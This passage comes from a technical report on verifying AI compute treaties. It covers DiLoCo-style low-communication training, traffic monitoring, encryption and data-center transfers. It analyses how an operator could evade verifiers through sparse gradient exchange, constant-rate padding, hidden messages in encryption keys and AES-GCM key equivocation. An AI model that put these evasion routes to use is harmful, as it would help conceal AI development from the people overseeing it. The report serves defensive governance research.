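In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya argues against relying on such totals because he expects that neither a model's total training computation nor the split between training and inference would be enough to detect covert development. He wants evidence that identifies every forward pass and suggests, among other rules, that developers record hash commitments to their checkpoints and training data. This would make the purpose of a computation easier to trace but require a far more demanding system. He leaves open how much hidden inference or reinforcement learning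 would matter.

An agreement could also count generation only when its output enters a declared training run. The verifier would multiply the number of generated tokens that the trainer read by two operations per active weight. This would be fairly easy to check, but it would miss rollouts that the operator generated and threw away. In Snowflake's run, those were about a quarter of the total.

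## Training methods that communicate less

Developers can also reduce communication during pretraining itself by training copies of a model separately for a while before combining their results. The best-known method is DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication), which Google researchers published in 2023 as a way for distant data centers to train one model over slow links.

### How DiLoCo works

Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, describe DiLoCo as a repeating round:

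1. Every copy starts from the same weights.
2. Each copy trains alone on its own share of the data for H steps, with an ordinary optimizer (the rule that turns gradients into changes to the weights).
3. Each copy subtracts its new weights from the ones it started with. The result, one number per weight, is its "outer gradient".
4. An all-reduce averages the outer gradients of all the copies.
5. A second, outer optimizer applies the average to the weights from the start of the round, and every copy begins the next round from the result.

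Suppose a weight starts a round at 0.50, and two copies of the model finish the round with it at 0.44 and 0.48. Their outer gradients are 0.06 and 0.02, which average 0.04, so the simplest outer optimizer would set the weight to 0.46, the average of the two copies' values. DiLoCo's outer optimizer also uses momentum, which carries part of the change from earlier rounds into the new one. Adding momentum gives a much better model than simple averaging.

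The copies exchange data only in step 4, so each copy sends data at an average rate of

bytes per exchange ÷ (H × step time).

With two-byte numbers, ten-second steps and many copies, each copy of the same 671-billion-parameter model sends about 2.7 terabytes per exchange. In ordinary training, copies exchange at every step, so each sends 270 gigabytes per second. Exchanging every 100 steps (H = 100) lowers the average to 2.7 gigabytes per second, and H = 500 lowers it to 0.54. If a copy occupies 16 nodes, H = 100 means about 170 megabytes per second for each node, a thirtieth of the rate at which a DeepSeek prefill node sends KV cache.

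The data rate depends little on the size of the model. On the same chips and with the same amount of text per step, a model with twice as many weights has twice as much to send but takes twice as long over each step. Charles and colleagues simulated how fast a link has to be for the chips to spend half their time computing. Ordinary training needed 105 Gb/s for a model with 10 billion weights and 127 Gb/s for one with 405 billion. DiLoCo, with an exchange every 100 steps, reduced those figures to 1.4 and 2.0 Gb/s. DeepSeek-V3 needed more, 324 Gb/s for ordinary training and 4.3 Gb/s with DiLoCo, because it is a mixture of experts, which has many weights to exchange relative to its computation.

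Computing power has a much stronger effect. If an operator gives each copy twice as many chips and the steps take half as long, the rate doubles. DiLoCo traffic is therefore easiest to notice when each link connects a lot of computing power.

### Overlap, compression and pipelines

Basic DiLoCo reduces total traffic but not its peak, as Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026) point out in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*. With H = 100, each accelerator in the earlier example with 128 accelerators per copy would still send at full speed for about 0.4 seconds, but only once every 17 minutes. A counter on every link would easily record these bursts. A sampler that monitored randomly chosen links for ten seconds each would miss the burst on about 99 visits out of 100.

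The bursts also leave the operator's chips idle while the data moves. Streaming DiLoCo, a version from 2025, divides the model into fragments and exchanges them at different steps of the round. The copies keep training while a fragment is in transit and incorporate the averaged version a few steps later. This lowers the peak traffic without changing the total. Douillard and colleagues used 24 fragments and rounds of 24 steps, so one fragment crossed the network at every step. The traffic from such a run looks more like ordinary training with a much smaller gradient than like isolated bursts. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) reports a further cut in waiting time, in tests on models with up to about a billion weights.

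Decoupled DiLoCo, the newest version from Google, also lets each group of chips work at its own speed. The groups send their fragments to a central "syncer", which runs on ordinary processors and averages whatever has arrived without waiting for slow groups. The main purpose is reliability. In a simulation of 1.2 million chips with frequent failures, it did useful work 88 percent of the time, compared with 58 percent for conventional training that carries on without the failed chips. Operators therefore have good reasons to use these methods even if they have nothing to hide, so a verifier may well find them in declared training runs.

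Compression makes each exchange smaller. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, describe a method called SparseLoCo, which divides the outer gradient into blocks of 4,096 numbers and sends only the 64 largest from each block. Each number takes 2 bits for its value and 12 for its position, so a block takes up

64 × 14 = 896 bits instead of 4,096 × 32 = 131,072,

which is 146 times smaller, or 73 times smaller than the same block in two-byte numbers. Each copy keeps what it left out and adds most of it to the next round's outer gradient, so small but persistent changes eventually get through. DeMo, a compression method from 2024, exchanges data at every step instead of once per round, but sends only a small part of the change that each machine has accumulated.

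All these methods need enough memory at each site for a whole copy of the model. SWARM, published in 2023, avoids this by splitting the model's layers among poorly connected machines and sending activations over the internet. When one machine drops out, others take over its work. Pipelines like this suit large models, because doubling the width of a layer roughly quadruples its arithmetic but only doubles the activations it passes on. They still need the network for every batch, so developers compress the activations as well. Cruz reports in *Orion-100B* that the company Macrocosmos reduced each transfer from 140.6 to 2.2 megabytes.

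### The cost in quality and computation

The 2023 DiLoCo experiments used models with at most 400 million weights, and a commenter on *INTELLECT-1 Release* complained that the paper lacked good measurements of compute efficiency. Charles and colleagues filled much of this gap by training models with 35 million to 10 billion weights, both with ordinary training and with DiLoCo, which made an exchange every 30 steps. They usually used 20 tokens of text per weight. The table shows how far DiLoCo's loss (its error in predicting unseen text) was above or below that of ordinary training.

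| Weights | 2 copies | 4 copies | 8 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 million | +0.5% | +1.5% | +3.1% |
| 550 million | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
| 10 billion | −0.2% | +0.3% | Not tested |

These differences look tiny, but it takes a lot of computation to reduce loss even slightly. In their fit for ordinary training, loss is proportional to model size to the power −0.095, and computation grows with the square of model size because larger models also train on more text. A loss that is 1.1 percent too high therefore corresponds to

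1.011^(2/0.095) ≈ 1.26,

or about 26 percent more computation for the same result. For the 90-million-weight model with eight copies, the same calculation gives 90 percent more. The conversion is rough, but it shows that the penalty shrinks as models grow and rises with the number of copies.

DiLoCo with a single copy saves no communication, yet it beat ordinary training at every model size. Some of DiLoCo's good results must therefore come from the outer momentum, and the penalty would look a little larger if DiLoCo were compared with ordinary training that had a similar improvement. Longer intervals between exchanges also raised the loss, though less in larger models.

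Google has since compared the methods on much more text. Douillard and colleagues trained a model with 5 billion weights on a trillion tokens, using eight groups of chips. It averaged 69.8 percent on text tests and 58.8 percent on image tests, compared with 70.1 and 58.7 percent for ordinary training. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) also reports that Google trained a 12-billion-weight model across four US regions over links of 2 to 5 Gb/s, more than 20 times faster than with conventional synchronization. In a simulation with eight data centers, the required bandwidth fell from 198 to 0.84 Gb/s.

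### The largest runs so far

Covenant-72B, published in March 2026, appears to be the largest model fully trained in this way. Lidin and colleagues compared it with two earlier models trained over the internet and two trained in ordinary clusters. MMLU is an exam with four options per question, so guessing scores about 25 percent. In HellaSwag, the model chooses the most sensible ending for a short passage.

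| Model | Weights | Tokens | Method | MMLU | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1.0 trillion | DiLoCo | 32.7% | 70.3% |
| Psyche Consilience | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | DeMo | 24.2% | 63.7% |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | SparseLoCo | 67.1% | 80.6% |
| LLM360 K2 | 65 billion | 1.4 trillion | Ordinary | 65.5% | 82.9% |
| Llama 2 70B | 70 billion | 2.0 trillion | Ordinary | 65.6% | 84.3% |

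Covenant-72B performs about as well as the two ordinary models despite training on less text. This doesn't measure the penalty from its training method, because the models trained on different data. Llama 2 dates from 2023, and better data could make up for a considerable penalty. *ImportAI 449* (2026) describes Covenant-72B as a model people would have been pleased to use in 2023 or 2024. Its training took about 4.8 × 10^23 operations, roughly an eightieth of the 3.8 × 10^25 that Meta reported for its largest Llama 3 model in 2024.

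Up to 20 participants contributed to each round, each with at least eight Nvidia B200 GPUs. Each trained independently for 20 minutes (30 steps) and then took 70 seconds on average to exchange updates, so communication took about 5.5 percent of the time. Each update was about 2 gigabytes, based on the compression figures. With 20 participants, each sent an average of 1.6 megabytes per second but received about 30, because it had to download everyone else's update.

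Ordinary training at the same pace would have required about 6.9 gigabytes per second in each direction, assuming two-byte gradients. Covenant's method reduced the sending rate about 4,400-fold and the receiving rate about 230-fold. Scher and Thiergart's cap of 125 kilobytes per second allowed for a 10,000-fold reduction, which was a cautious but plausible assumption.

Lidin and colleagues say no participant exceeded 110 megabits per second for uploads or 500 megabits per second for downloads. But at 500 megabits per second, downloading 19 updates of 2 gigabytes each would take ten minutes, not 70 seconds. They may have meant megabytes, in which case the run needed much faster connections than most homes have.

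Larger models have been trained only in trial runs. Orion-100B split a model with 100 billion weights among 16 single GPUs in different places, with three copies in all. According to Cruz, it ran at about 65 percent of the speed of a comparable data center. Macrocosmos stopped the trial to save money after 1.1 billion tokens, a thousandth of what Covenant-72B trained on. The trial therefore provides no evidence about the quality of a finished model. 0G's *DiLoCoX 107B decentralized AI training* claims a 357-fold gain in communication efficiency for a training framework tested at 107 billion weights, but contrasts this with Covenant's finished model. On a smaller scale, Pluralis reports training a 7.5-billion-weight model on more than 1,700 consumer GPUs.

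Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* finds that decentralized training is growing about 20-fold a year and is technically feasible for the largest models, but that decentralized developers are unlikely to gather enough chips to train such models this decade. This is less reassuring for a treaty, because a state or large company may already own enough chips.

### DiLoCo in the July 2026 experiment

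Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested whether DiLoCo would get past the traffic alarm on their four-GPU cluster. They trained the eight-billion-parameter Llama model on two nodes that worked separately and exchanged data every 500 steps. Traffic between the nodes fell from over 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes. The links had carried a steady 2 gigabytes per second, but with DiLoCo they were quiet except for occasional spikes of 0.15 to 0.20 gigabytes per second. The alarm still went off because the spikes were at least 150 times its threshold of 1 megabyte per second.

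The total fell a hundredfold, but an exchange every 500 steps should have reduced it several hundredfold, because a DiLoCo exchange moves roughly as much data as one ordinary step. The two runs may have differed in length or number format, but the published account doesn't explain the gap. If the spikes are five-minute averages, as in other plots from the experiment, each represents 45 to 60 gigabytes, and the whole run would have contained only about two exchanges.

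The result shows that the alarm can catch basic DiLoCo, but the experiment did not include overlapped exchanges or compression, which make the traffic spikes lower or smaller. The model was also small and already trained. The paper reports that DiLoCo preserved training progress but gives no figures for the quality of the resulting model, so it is unclear how much useful training an operator would have gained.

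The same limit would constrain basic DiLoCo much more if it were enforced as a hard cap than if it only triggered an alarm. For the 671-billion-parameter model, one uncompressed exchange between two copies would take more than two weeks at 1 megabyte per second. Sarbakysh and Moskvin warn that better distributed training methods may eventually work within such limits.

### Chips with ordinary internet connections

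Another question is whether an agreement can safely ignore small groups of chips that have only ordinary internet connections. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft agreement set a registration threshold of 16 H100s and already banned secret training spread over smaller groups, but such a ban is hard to enforce if nobody has to register those groups.

Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, built a simulator to estimate how much training such groups could do together. The main scenario assumes connections of 100 Mb/s and up to two years of training. The simulator starts with the number of operations the chips perform and subtracts several losses. Exchanging updates infrequently reduces the total by 2 to 10 percent, and compressing the updates reduces it by about 1 percent. Averaging copies of the model that have learned from different data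 usually causes the largest loss, between 10 and 85 percent, which grows with the number of copies. Small groups also lack the memory for a large model, so they train a small one for longer than is efficient.

Rahman concludes that such groups could exceed every threshold in current or proposed rules. The hardware would cost an estimated $1.6 million for 10^24 operations, $31 million for 10^25 and $3.8 billion for 10^26. For 10^25 operations, that is about three times the cost of using a single cluster. These estimates include the losses from distributing the work, but not the loss from the poor choice of model size. Accounting for both, the 10^26 run would produce a model about as good as one from an efficient ordinary run of 2 × 10^25 operations. A developer could therefore break the rule and still have a much weaker model than a competitor with a normal data center.

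The larger estimates are very uncertain. Rahman estimated the losses from experiments with at most 16 copies and 16 billion weights, then extrapolated to models 10 to 300 times as large, with up to 250 times as many copies. Covenant-72B, the largest real test, used about 1/200 of 10^26 operations. Rahman also treats Covenant's short exchanges as confirmation that distributed chips can spend most of their time computing. If Covenant's connections were much faster than reported, its exchanges are weaker evidence that this is possible over ordinary internet connections.

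MIRI has changed its draft in response. Operators would now also have to register any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of accelerator memory, the amount in 16 H100s. MIRI estimates that this would nearly double the cost of a secret run and require five times as many groups of chips. More sites would mean more technicians who might report the operation and more places for inspectors to find.

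### Whether traffic can still reveal training

Researchers disagree about how much low-communication training weakens traffic-based detection. Rahman thinks bandwidth caps and internet monitoring are probably ineffective against a determined developer, and puts more trust in chip tracking, whistleblowers and inspections. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, written after about a week of research, also concludes that current prototypes for restricting traffic between servers would probably not work. Sarbakysh and Moskvin are more hopeful because the low-communication training they tried was still easy to distinguish from inference.

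They disagree partly because they consider different settings. Rahman considers hidden chips scattered among millions of internet connections, where nobody can install taps or restrict everyone's bandwidth. In a declared data center, a verifier could limit links to far below ordinary internet speeds. Rahman's own estimates suggest that this would help, since slowing the connections from 100 to 10 Mb/s (1.25 megabytes per second) raises the hardware cost of a 10^25 run from $31 million to $2.8 billion. The increase would probably be smaller in a data center, because its groups of chips could be larger and the operator would need to average fewer copies.

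A tight limit is only possible if lawful work can run under it. Covenant's participants each received about 30 megabytes per second, thousands of times more than the text traffic in Sarbakysh and Moskvin's experiment. But a DeepSeek prefill node sends 5.2 gigabytes of KV cache per second, and even the newer hybrid models can produce hundreds of megabytes per second. A limit loose enough to allow this serving traffic would also allow a training run like Covenant's, even if its operators did nothing to disguise it.

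The verifier would then have to look at the pattern of the traffic. SparseLoCo sends the same number of values from every block, so a model's updates are always the same size, and in Covenant's run they came at regular intervals. KV cache transfers vary with users' prompts. This difference is useful when the operator is honest, but Rahman expects that a developer with spare bandwidth could make the timing irregular without slowing the training.

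Any limit based on current methods may also become outdated quickly. Rahman originally assumed 16-fold compression in the simulator, then raised the figure to 150-fold after Covenant's results. The extra computation is a more lasting problem for the operator, though better methods may reduce that too. If a hidden run needs three times as many chips as an ordinary one, the operator has three times as many chip-hours to explain when the verifier checks what the data center's accelerators were doing.

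## What encryption hides and what it leaves visible

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. A tap on an encrypted link still copies every bit, but the verifier can't read the payload or compare it with a rerun of the declared work. The sizes and timing of transfers usually remain visible, so most tests based on volume and pattern still work. Losing the payload matters most when an operator disguises training as another workload, such as a turbulence simulation. The metadata may then match the declaration perfectly, and only the payload would expose the disguise.

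### Where encryption acts

MACsec protects a single cable. The devices at each end encrypt every Ethernet frame (the unit of data on the link) before sending it and decrypt it on arrival, so the data is readable inside every switch along the way. A tap on the cable records each frame's length, time, and unencrypted hardware addresses. In many large networks those addresses belong to the two neighboring switches, so a tap between switches doesn't reveal which nodes are exchanging data. A tap on a node's own cable identifies at least that node.

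IPsec can keep data encrypted through all the switches between two hosts. The switches use the hosts' addresses to deliver the packets, so those addresses stay unencrypted and a tap can read them. An operator can also run IPsec between two gateways that encrypt whole packets and wrap them inside new ones, so a tap between the gateways sees only the gateways' addresses. PSP, a protocol that Google published in 2022, similarly encrypts traffic but supports very large numbers of connections by moving the encryption into the network cards.

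TLS works between applications, such as a web browser and a chatbot service. It hides what they send but not how much. As McDonald and Bar Or (2025), in *Whisper Leak*, explain, the usual ciphers preserve length apart from a small fixed addition:

encrypted size = original size + constant.

A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a processor that the machine's owner can't read. The hardware holds the keys and keeps them from the software that runs the machine, so a customer can rent the machine without trusting the cloud company. Nvidia's version, called confidential computing, still leaves some metadata visible. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) found that observers on the host could monitor some details of the commands sent to the GPU, and recommended encrypting them and disguising their timing.

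| Method | Where it acts | What a tap still records |
|---|---|---|
| MACsec | On one cable | Sizes, timing, direction, addresses of the devices at each end |
| IPsec | Between hosts or gateways | Sizes, timing, direction, addresses of the hosts or gateways |
| PSP | Between hosts' network cards | The same as IPsec, and sometimes part of the inner header |
| TLS | Between applications | Sizes, timing, direction, addresses and port numbers |
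| Trusted execution environment | Inside chips and on some links between them | Probably the timing and volume of traffic on those links |

These methods barely change the size or timing of a gradient exchange. In the example with 128 accelerators per copy of the model, each accelerator sends about 21 gigabytes per step, or roughly 5 million packets of 4,096 bytes. MACsec adds at most 32 bytes to each packet, less than 1 percent, so the burst would still last about 0.42 seconds and recur every ten seconds.

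Many clusters send this data using RoCE v2, a protocol for direct transfers between the memories of different machines. Avesani and colleagues note that standard tools can often analyze this traffic because it travels in ordinary internet packets. Encryption would hide the RoCE headers, but a verifier can work without them. The program that sorted a cloud provider's training jobs into groups needed only the timing, size, endpoints and route of each flow, and in the worst cases encryption hides only the endpoints. Encryption also doesn't change the volume of data sent between each pair of GPUs, which a verifier can calculate from the declared configuration, according to *Analyzing Communication Predictability in LLM Training*.

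### Encryption on accelerator links in late 2026

Cankaya wrote in April 2026 that most leading AI computing ran on unencrypted internal networks. He treats Nvidia as the exception and says, without giving a source, that the accelerator links of Google, Amazon, AMD, Cerebras and Groq are unencrypted.

Even Nvidia's hardware mostly supports his claim. On the H100, NVLink is unprotected even in confidential mode, according to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025). The next generation, Blackwell, can encrypt NVLink, but confidential mode also needs a CPU that supports it. Nvidia lists confidential computing as unavailable on Grace, the CPU in its Blackwell NVL72 racks, and supported on the newer Vera. The Vera Rubin NVL72, announced in January 2026, can encrypt every connection among its 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs, according to VentureBeat. But Nvidia's *Confidential AI Solutions* presents the feature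 as something customers turn on for the workloads they want to protect.

Turning on confidential computing slows training. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compared the same eight-GPU server with the mode on and off. Encryption reduced NVLink bandwidth by roughly 10 to 18 percent. With good configuration, serving a model lost only 1 to 3 percent of its throughput, but training with two-byte numbers took 11 to 13 percent longer, and one test with one-byte numbers took 24 percent longer. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which has an interest in reporting small slowdowns, so the training figures are more convincing than the serving ones.

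Training across several servers is harder still. Network cards normally read GPU memory directly, but confidential mode blocks this, so the data has to pass through the CPU at both ends. Asad and Grunseid didn't measure transfers between servers, but they report speeds of 3.5 to 10 gigabytes per second between CPU and GPU, depending on the test. At those speeds, the 21-gigabyte exchange would take two to six seconds instead of 0.42. A state that badly wanted to hide a training run might accept that delay, but a company in a commercial race probably wouldn't.

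The mode also doesn't encrypt traffic between servers, so other software has to. Nvidia's hardware encryption therefore mostly covers the copper links inside a server or rack, which are hard to tap, and leaves out the optical links, where taps are practical. This may change. Asad and Grunseid describe a standard, TDISP, that would bring the network card inside the protected area. Cankaya expects low-overhead encryption of direct transfers between servers to need Rubin-generation hardware at the earliest.

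Cankaya's list of companies covers the dedicated links between accelerators. It provides little evidence about ordinary data-center networks, which some operators encrypt. Google built PSP for this purpose, and Amazon's cloud automatically encrypts traffic between many types of server. An operator that sends KV caches or gradients over such a network may already be encrypting them. Cankaya's claim is therefore probably right for links inside racks and pods, but less certain for longer links. There seems to be no published count of how many AI clusters have encryption turned on.

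### What outsiders can learn from encrypted traffic

The best evidence that metadata remains visible despite encryption comes from attacks on chatbot users' privacy. McDonald and Bar Or of Microsoft tested whether someone watching a TLS connection could tell that a user was asking about a particular topic. They sent 28 commercial models 100 versions of a question about the legality of money laundering, repeating each version 100 times, along with about 11,700 unrelated questions. They trained classifiers on the sizes and timing of the encrypted replies.

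Each classifier's score combines the share of target questions it found with the share of its alarms that were correct. Random guessing would score about 46 percent, because that was the share of target questions in the data. The best classifier scored at least 97 percent for 17 of the models and 71 percent for the most resistant one.

McDonald and Bar Or also project that for many models, an observer could find 5 to 20 percent of the target conversations without any false alarms, even if only one conversation in 10,000 was about the topic. The data can't support that. Even if a classifier raised no false alarms on 11,700 unrelated questions, its true false-alarm rate could be as high as one in 3,900. At that rate, 10,000 ordinary conversations would produce two or three false alarms, compared with at most 0.2 correct detections on average. McDonald and Bar Or themselves advise caution about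 these projections. A verifier looking for rare violations would face the same problem.

Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, tested whether encrypted traffic reveals which model is answering. They ran ten open models on their own server and recorded 60,000 encrypted exchanges. A classifier using the sizes, directions and timing of the traffic identified the correct model 97.7 percent of the time, and which of six kinds of request the user had made 76.7 percent of the time. In a separate test with groups of AI agents working together, it identified which of ten kinds of task they were doing up to 90.7 percent of the time.

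This could help a verifier check a declaration that a pod was serving a particular model, but it would be less useful for finding an undeclared model. The classifier could only output one of the ten models it was trained on, so it would have mislabeled any other model as one of those ten. Timing would probably also be less distinctive in a production service that batches many users' requests on shared hardware.

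There is much less evidence about training. *FLARE* (2025) studied federated learning, in which many devices train a shared model on their own data and send updates to a server. It used encrypted Wi-Fi traffic to distinguish two older families of neural network, one common in image recognition and the other in processing sequences. *FLINT* (2026) examined 5G radio signals and found that coarse statistics weren't enough to separate modern model families.

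*NVBleed* (Marquez, 2025) comes closest to testing an accelerator cluster. It used delays and activity counters on NVLink to recognize 18 scientific and deep-learning programs, but the observer was software on the same machine, and the study didn't test encrypted links. No published experiment seems to have put taps on the encrypted links of a training cluster. The argument that such taps would work rests mainly on the size of gradient exchanges, so it is fairly strong for ordinary training but weak for low-communication methods.

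### Padding and constant-rate sending

An operator can also try to hide the metadata by adding junk data. After the Microsoft researchers warned them, OpenAI and Microsoft adopted a mild form of this, adding text of random length to each piece of a streamed answer. In a test on one model, this lowered the classifier's score only from 97.5 to 92.9 percent. Inserting fake packets at random intervals had a similar effect on another model and typically doubled or tripled the traffic.

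Sending equal-sized packets at a constant rate gives much stronger protection. When the machine has no real data to send, it sends junk, so a tap records the same stream at all times. This works only with encryption, because a verifier who sampled the payload on an unencrypted link would find data that the operator couldn't explain.

The overhead depends on the chosen rate. The table shows it for the accelerator that sends 21 gigabytes every ten seconds over a 400 Gb/s link, assuming that training waits for each exchange to finish.

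| Constant rate | Time for one gradient exchange | Length of a training step | Share of traffic that is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 Gb/s | 0.42 s | 10.0 s | 4% |
| 200 Gb/s | 0.84 s | 10.4 s | 8% |
| 100 Gb/s | 1.68 s | 11.3 s | 15% |
| 50 Gb/s | 3.36 s | 12.9 s | 26% |

If every accelerator sent a constant 100 Gb/s, the operator would lose about a ninth of its training speed, and a tap would no longer record any bursts. But the constant stream would be conspicuous if other clusters didn't send one, so the operator would have to pad its inference clusters to the same level to make training and inference look alike. A 72-GPU rack that serves a whole model sends about 1.4 Gb/s of packaged text, so padding every GPU's link to 100 Gb/s would multiply its traffic by 5,000. This is more practical than it sounds, because the links already exist and an Ethernet link transmits filler signals even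 when it has no data. However, the padding would still load the switches and leave less room for real traffic.

Padding can only add traffic. It can make an inference cluster look like a training cluster, but it can't make 270 gigabytes of gradients per second fit under a cap of a few megabytes. It is therefore a much bigger problem for pattern-based classifiers than for caps. Padding could still weaken a cap indirectly if an operator cited users' privacy to justify padding and then asked for a higher limit to accommodate the extra traffic.

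### Readable or encrypted at the edge

Where a verifier should put the outermost tap depends on whether traffic is still encrypted when it reaches the building, and two works by Cankaya disagree on this. His April research note says the user's TLS connection typically ends at a server near the user, so traffic is often already readable at the facility boundary. A 2026 machine-learning conference paper by Cankaya and colleagues says packets arrive encrypted and a gateway inside the building decrypts them.

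Both can be right about parts of the route. The user's encrypted connection may end hundreds of kilometers away, and the company may then encrypt the data again to send it across its private network. The research note allows for this second encryption and says the operator would hold the keys. Large companies with many sites have good reason to encrypt the second leg, so the later paper probably describes them better, but a smaller operator may well leave it unencrypted.

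If the traffic is readable at the boundary, the verifier can tap the few fibers that leave the building and fingerprint the requests and answers. If the traffic is encrypted there, the tap can fingerprint only the encrypted data, and those fingerprints are useless until the operator supplies the keys. Cankaya and colleagues therefore suggest placing the tap just inside the gateway, between the point of decryption and the network that leads to the accelerators.

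Tapping the network between the accelerators and the gateway makes the data easier to check, but it gives inspectors more to confirm. With a tap at the site boundary, they have to confirm that no other cable leaves the site. With a tap further in, they also have to confirm that no cable bypasses the tap to connect the accelerators to the gateway or anything else on the far side. A verifier who didn't trust those inspections might prefer to tap the boundary and demand the encryption keys.

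### What an agreement could require

The simplest rule is that data on tapped links must be unencrypted. If Cankaya is right about current practice, many operators would need to change little inside their clusters. An operator that uses MACsec could switch it off only on the tapped cable. IPsec, PSP and TLS protect the data along the whole route, so the operator would have to switch them off for the whole route or decrypt the data before it reaches the tap.

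Operators' main objection is that the tap's splitter would give readable weights and activations to a box that a rival helped design. They would have to rely on inspections of the box and on monitoring everything it sends out. Customers who pay for confidential computing would also lose their protection against the cloud company. Cankaya replies that taps could detect a company moving customers' data out of the building, but the company could still read the data without moving it.

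Alternatively, the operator could keep encrypting the data and disclose the keys after a session ends. The tap would fingerprint the encrypted data, and the operator would store the original data and the key. If the verifier later questioned a fingerprint, the operator would put both into a jointly secured computing cluster, which would encrypt the data again and check that the fingerprint matched. For the randomly sampled links of the compute fabric, the tap could store the encrypted sample instead of a fingerprint, and the cluster could decrypt it.

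The keys are easier to store than to protect. Cankaya assumes 10,000 requests per second for a cluster of 100,000 GPUs, so even a separate 32-byte key for every request would take up only 28 gigabytes a day. But systems normally delete session keys so that a thief can't use them to decrypt old recordings, and an archive of keys would be an attractive target.

A dishonest operator could also exploit the encryption keys. Cankaya and colleagues warn that an operator who chooses the keys freely could hide messages in them. They suggest that both parties generate the keys together, each contributing random numbers that it has committed to in advance. The operator should also record a hash of each key when the session starts. Otherwise, with AES-GCM, a very common cipher, an operator could construct an encrypted message that decrypts without error under two different keys, and later disclose whichever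 key gave the more innocent result.

Key disclosure fails when the keys exist only inside a trusted execution environment. In Nvidia's system, the GPU releases its session keys only to software that has passed a check, and the host never receives them. Cankaya says that if the hardware creates temporary keys and destroys them afterwards, neither the operator nor the manufacturer can recover them. Even an honest operator therefore couldn't hand over the keys, which gives a dishonest one an excuse for not doing so.

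Cankaya suggests that an active tap might sit in the middle of such a connection, decrypting the data from one side and re-encrypting it for the other. These systems are designed to reject unknown devices in that position, so the chip's manufacturer would probably have to help. The verifier's checks could instead run inside the protected area, but then both states would have to trust the manufacturer. It would be easier to ban confidential mode on the links that an agreement covers. Random samples would help enforce the ban, because an operator whose links were still encrypted couldn't produce data that matched the samples.

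A verifier doesn't need decryption keys to check limits on the volume, size and timing of traffic. The agreement could cap the volume, or require packets of fixed size at a fixed rate so that the operator can't hide signals in their timing. A cap works on encrypted traffic because the device that enforces it only counts bytes. The verifier could combine the cap with readings of the GPUs' power use, which Asad and Grunseid could still take in confidential mode.

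An agreement might therefore allow confidential mode only in racks that each serve a whole model and send little data to each other. A cap of 200 megabytes per second per rack would leave room for packaged text but make ordinary training impractically slow. It would still allow a low-communication training run like Covenant-72B's, and the verifier could not read the payloads to tell the run's updates from customers' text.

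## Links between a facility and the outside world

Even when encryption hides the contents, the amount of data entering and leaving a building can be informative, because ordinary traffic is fairly light. Cankaya's data center with 200,000 GPUs sends chatbot users about 600 Gb/s. The users send only about 11 Gb/s of text, assuming DeepSeek's production rates and about four bytes per prompt token.

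A verifier could look for training data entering the facility, a checkpoint leaving it, or gradients passing between sites. Training data and checkpoints are easy to hide among other large files, but gradients are much harder to hide unless the operator uses low-communication training.

### Training data coming in

A large language model might train on 15 trillion tokens, which take up 30 to 60 terabytes at two to four bytes each. A 100 Gb/s link carries 12.5 gigabytes per second, so the larger figure takes

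60 × 10^12 bytes ÷ (12.5 × 10^9 bytes per second) = 4,800 seconds, or 80 minutes,

and the smaller one takes 40. The chatbot's users would need about 12 hours to send 60 terabytes of text, so a transfer at full speed would stand out on the incoming side. But a training run works through its data over weeks, and the operator can send the data just as slowly. Over 30 days, 60 terabytes averages less than 0.2 Gb/s, under 2 percent of what the users send.

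Ten million hours of video, compressed to 5 megabits per second, would take up 22.5 petabytes (a petabyte is 1,000 terabytes). That is 375 times the size of the larger text dataset, and transferring it would fill the same link for three weeks. A developer could shrink the video by lowering the picture quality, or by converting it elsewhere into the compact form that the model trains on. At a tenth of the data rate, the transfer would take about two days.

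Faster links also shorten the transfer. *How we evolved Google's global and data center networks* (Koley and Singh, 2026) describes a connection that Google sells to cloud customers in steps of 3.2 terabits per second (Tb/s). It cuts the time to transfer one petabyte from 22.2 hours to 0.7 hours.

| Transfer | Size | At 100 Gb/s | At 3.2 Tb/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text, 15 trillion tokens | 30 to 60 TB | 40 to 80 minutes | 1.3 to 2.5 minutes |
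| Video, 10 million hours | 22.5 PB | 21 days | 16 hours |
| One trillion weights | 2 TB | 2.7 minutes | 5 seconds |
| The same model's full training state | 14 TB | 19 minutes | 35 seconds |

Google offers these connections because customers often keep their training data on their own premises or in other clouds. It is therefore normal for a cloud data center to receive a few petabytes of data. Such a transfer may well mean that somebody plans to train a model, but it doesn't show how large the model is, and an agreement would probably allow small models.

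### Checkpoints going out

One trillion weights at two bytes each take up 2 terabytes. A checkpoint that lets training resume is larger because, for each weight, it usually also includes a more precise copy and two running averages, at four bytes each. That brings the total to 14 bytes per weight, or 14 terabytes.

The data center in Cankaya's example sends its users 2 terabytes every 27 seconds, so sending out one model hardly changes the day's total. A transfer of that size can also have many innocent explanations. Operators back up their disks to other sites, and a company that serves a model from ten data centers has to send the weights to each of them. The size of a file doesn't identify its contents either. A 14-terabyte file could be the training state of a trillion-weight model, a finished model with seven trillion weights, or a customer's archive.

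Repeated transfers are more informative. If an operator copied the full 14-terabyte training state to another site every hour, the link would carry an average of 31 Gb/s. Each copy would be the same size, whereas a routine backup usually sends only what has changed, so its size varies from day to day. The direction of transfers also helps a little, because a site that trains models sends out new weights, while a site that only serves them mostly receives weights. One exception is reinforcement learning spread over several sites, such as Cursor's, where distant clusters that only generate text are part of the training but keep receiving new weights from the trainers.

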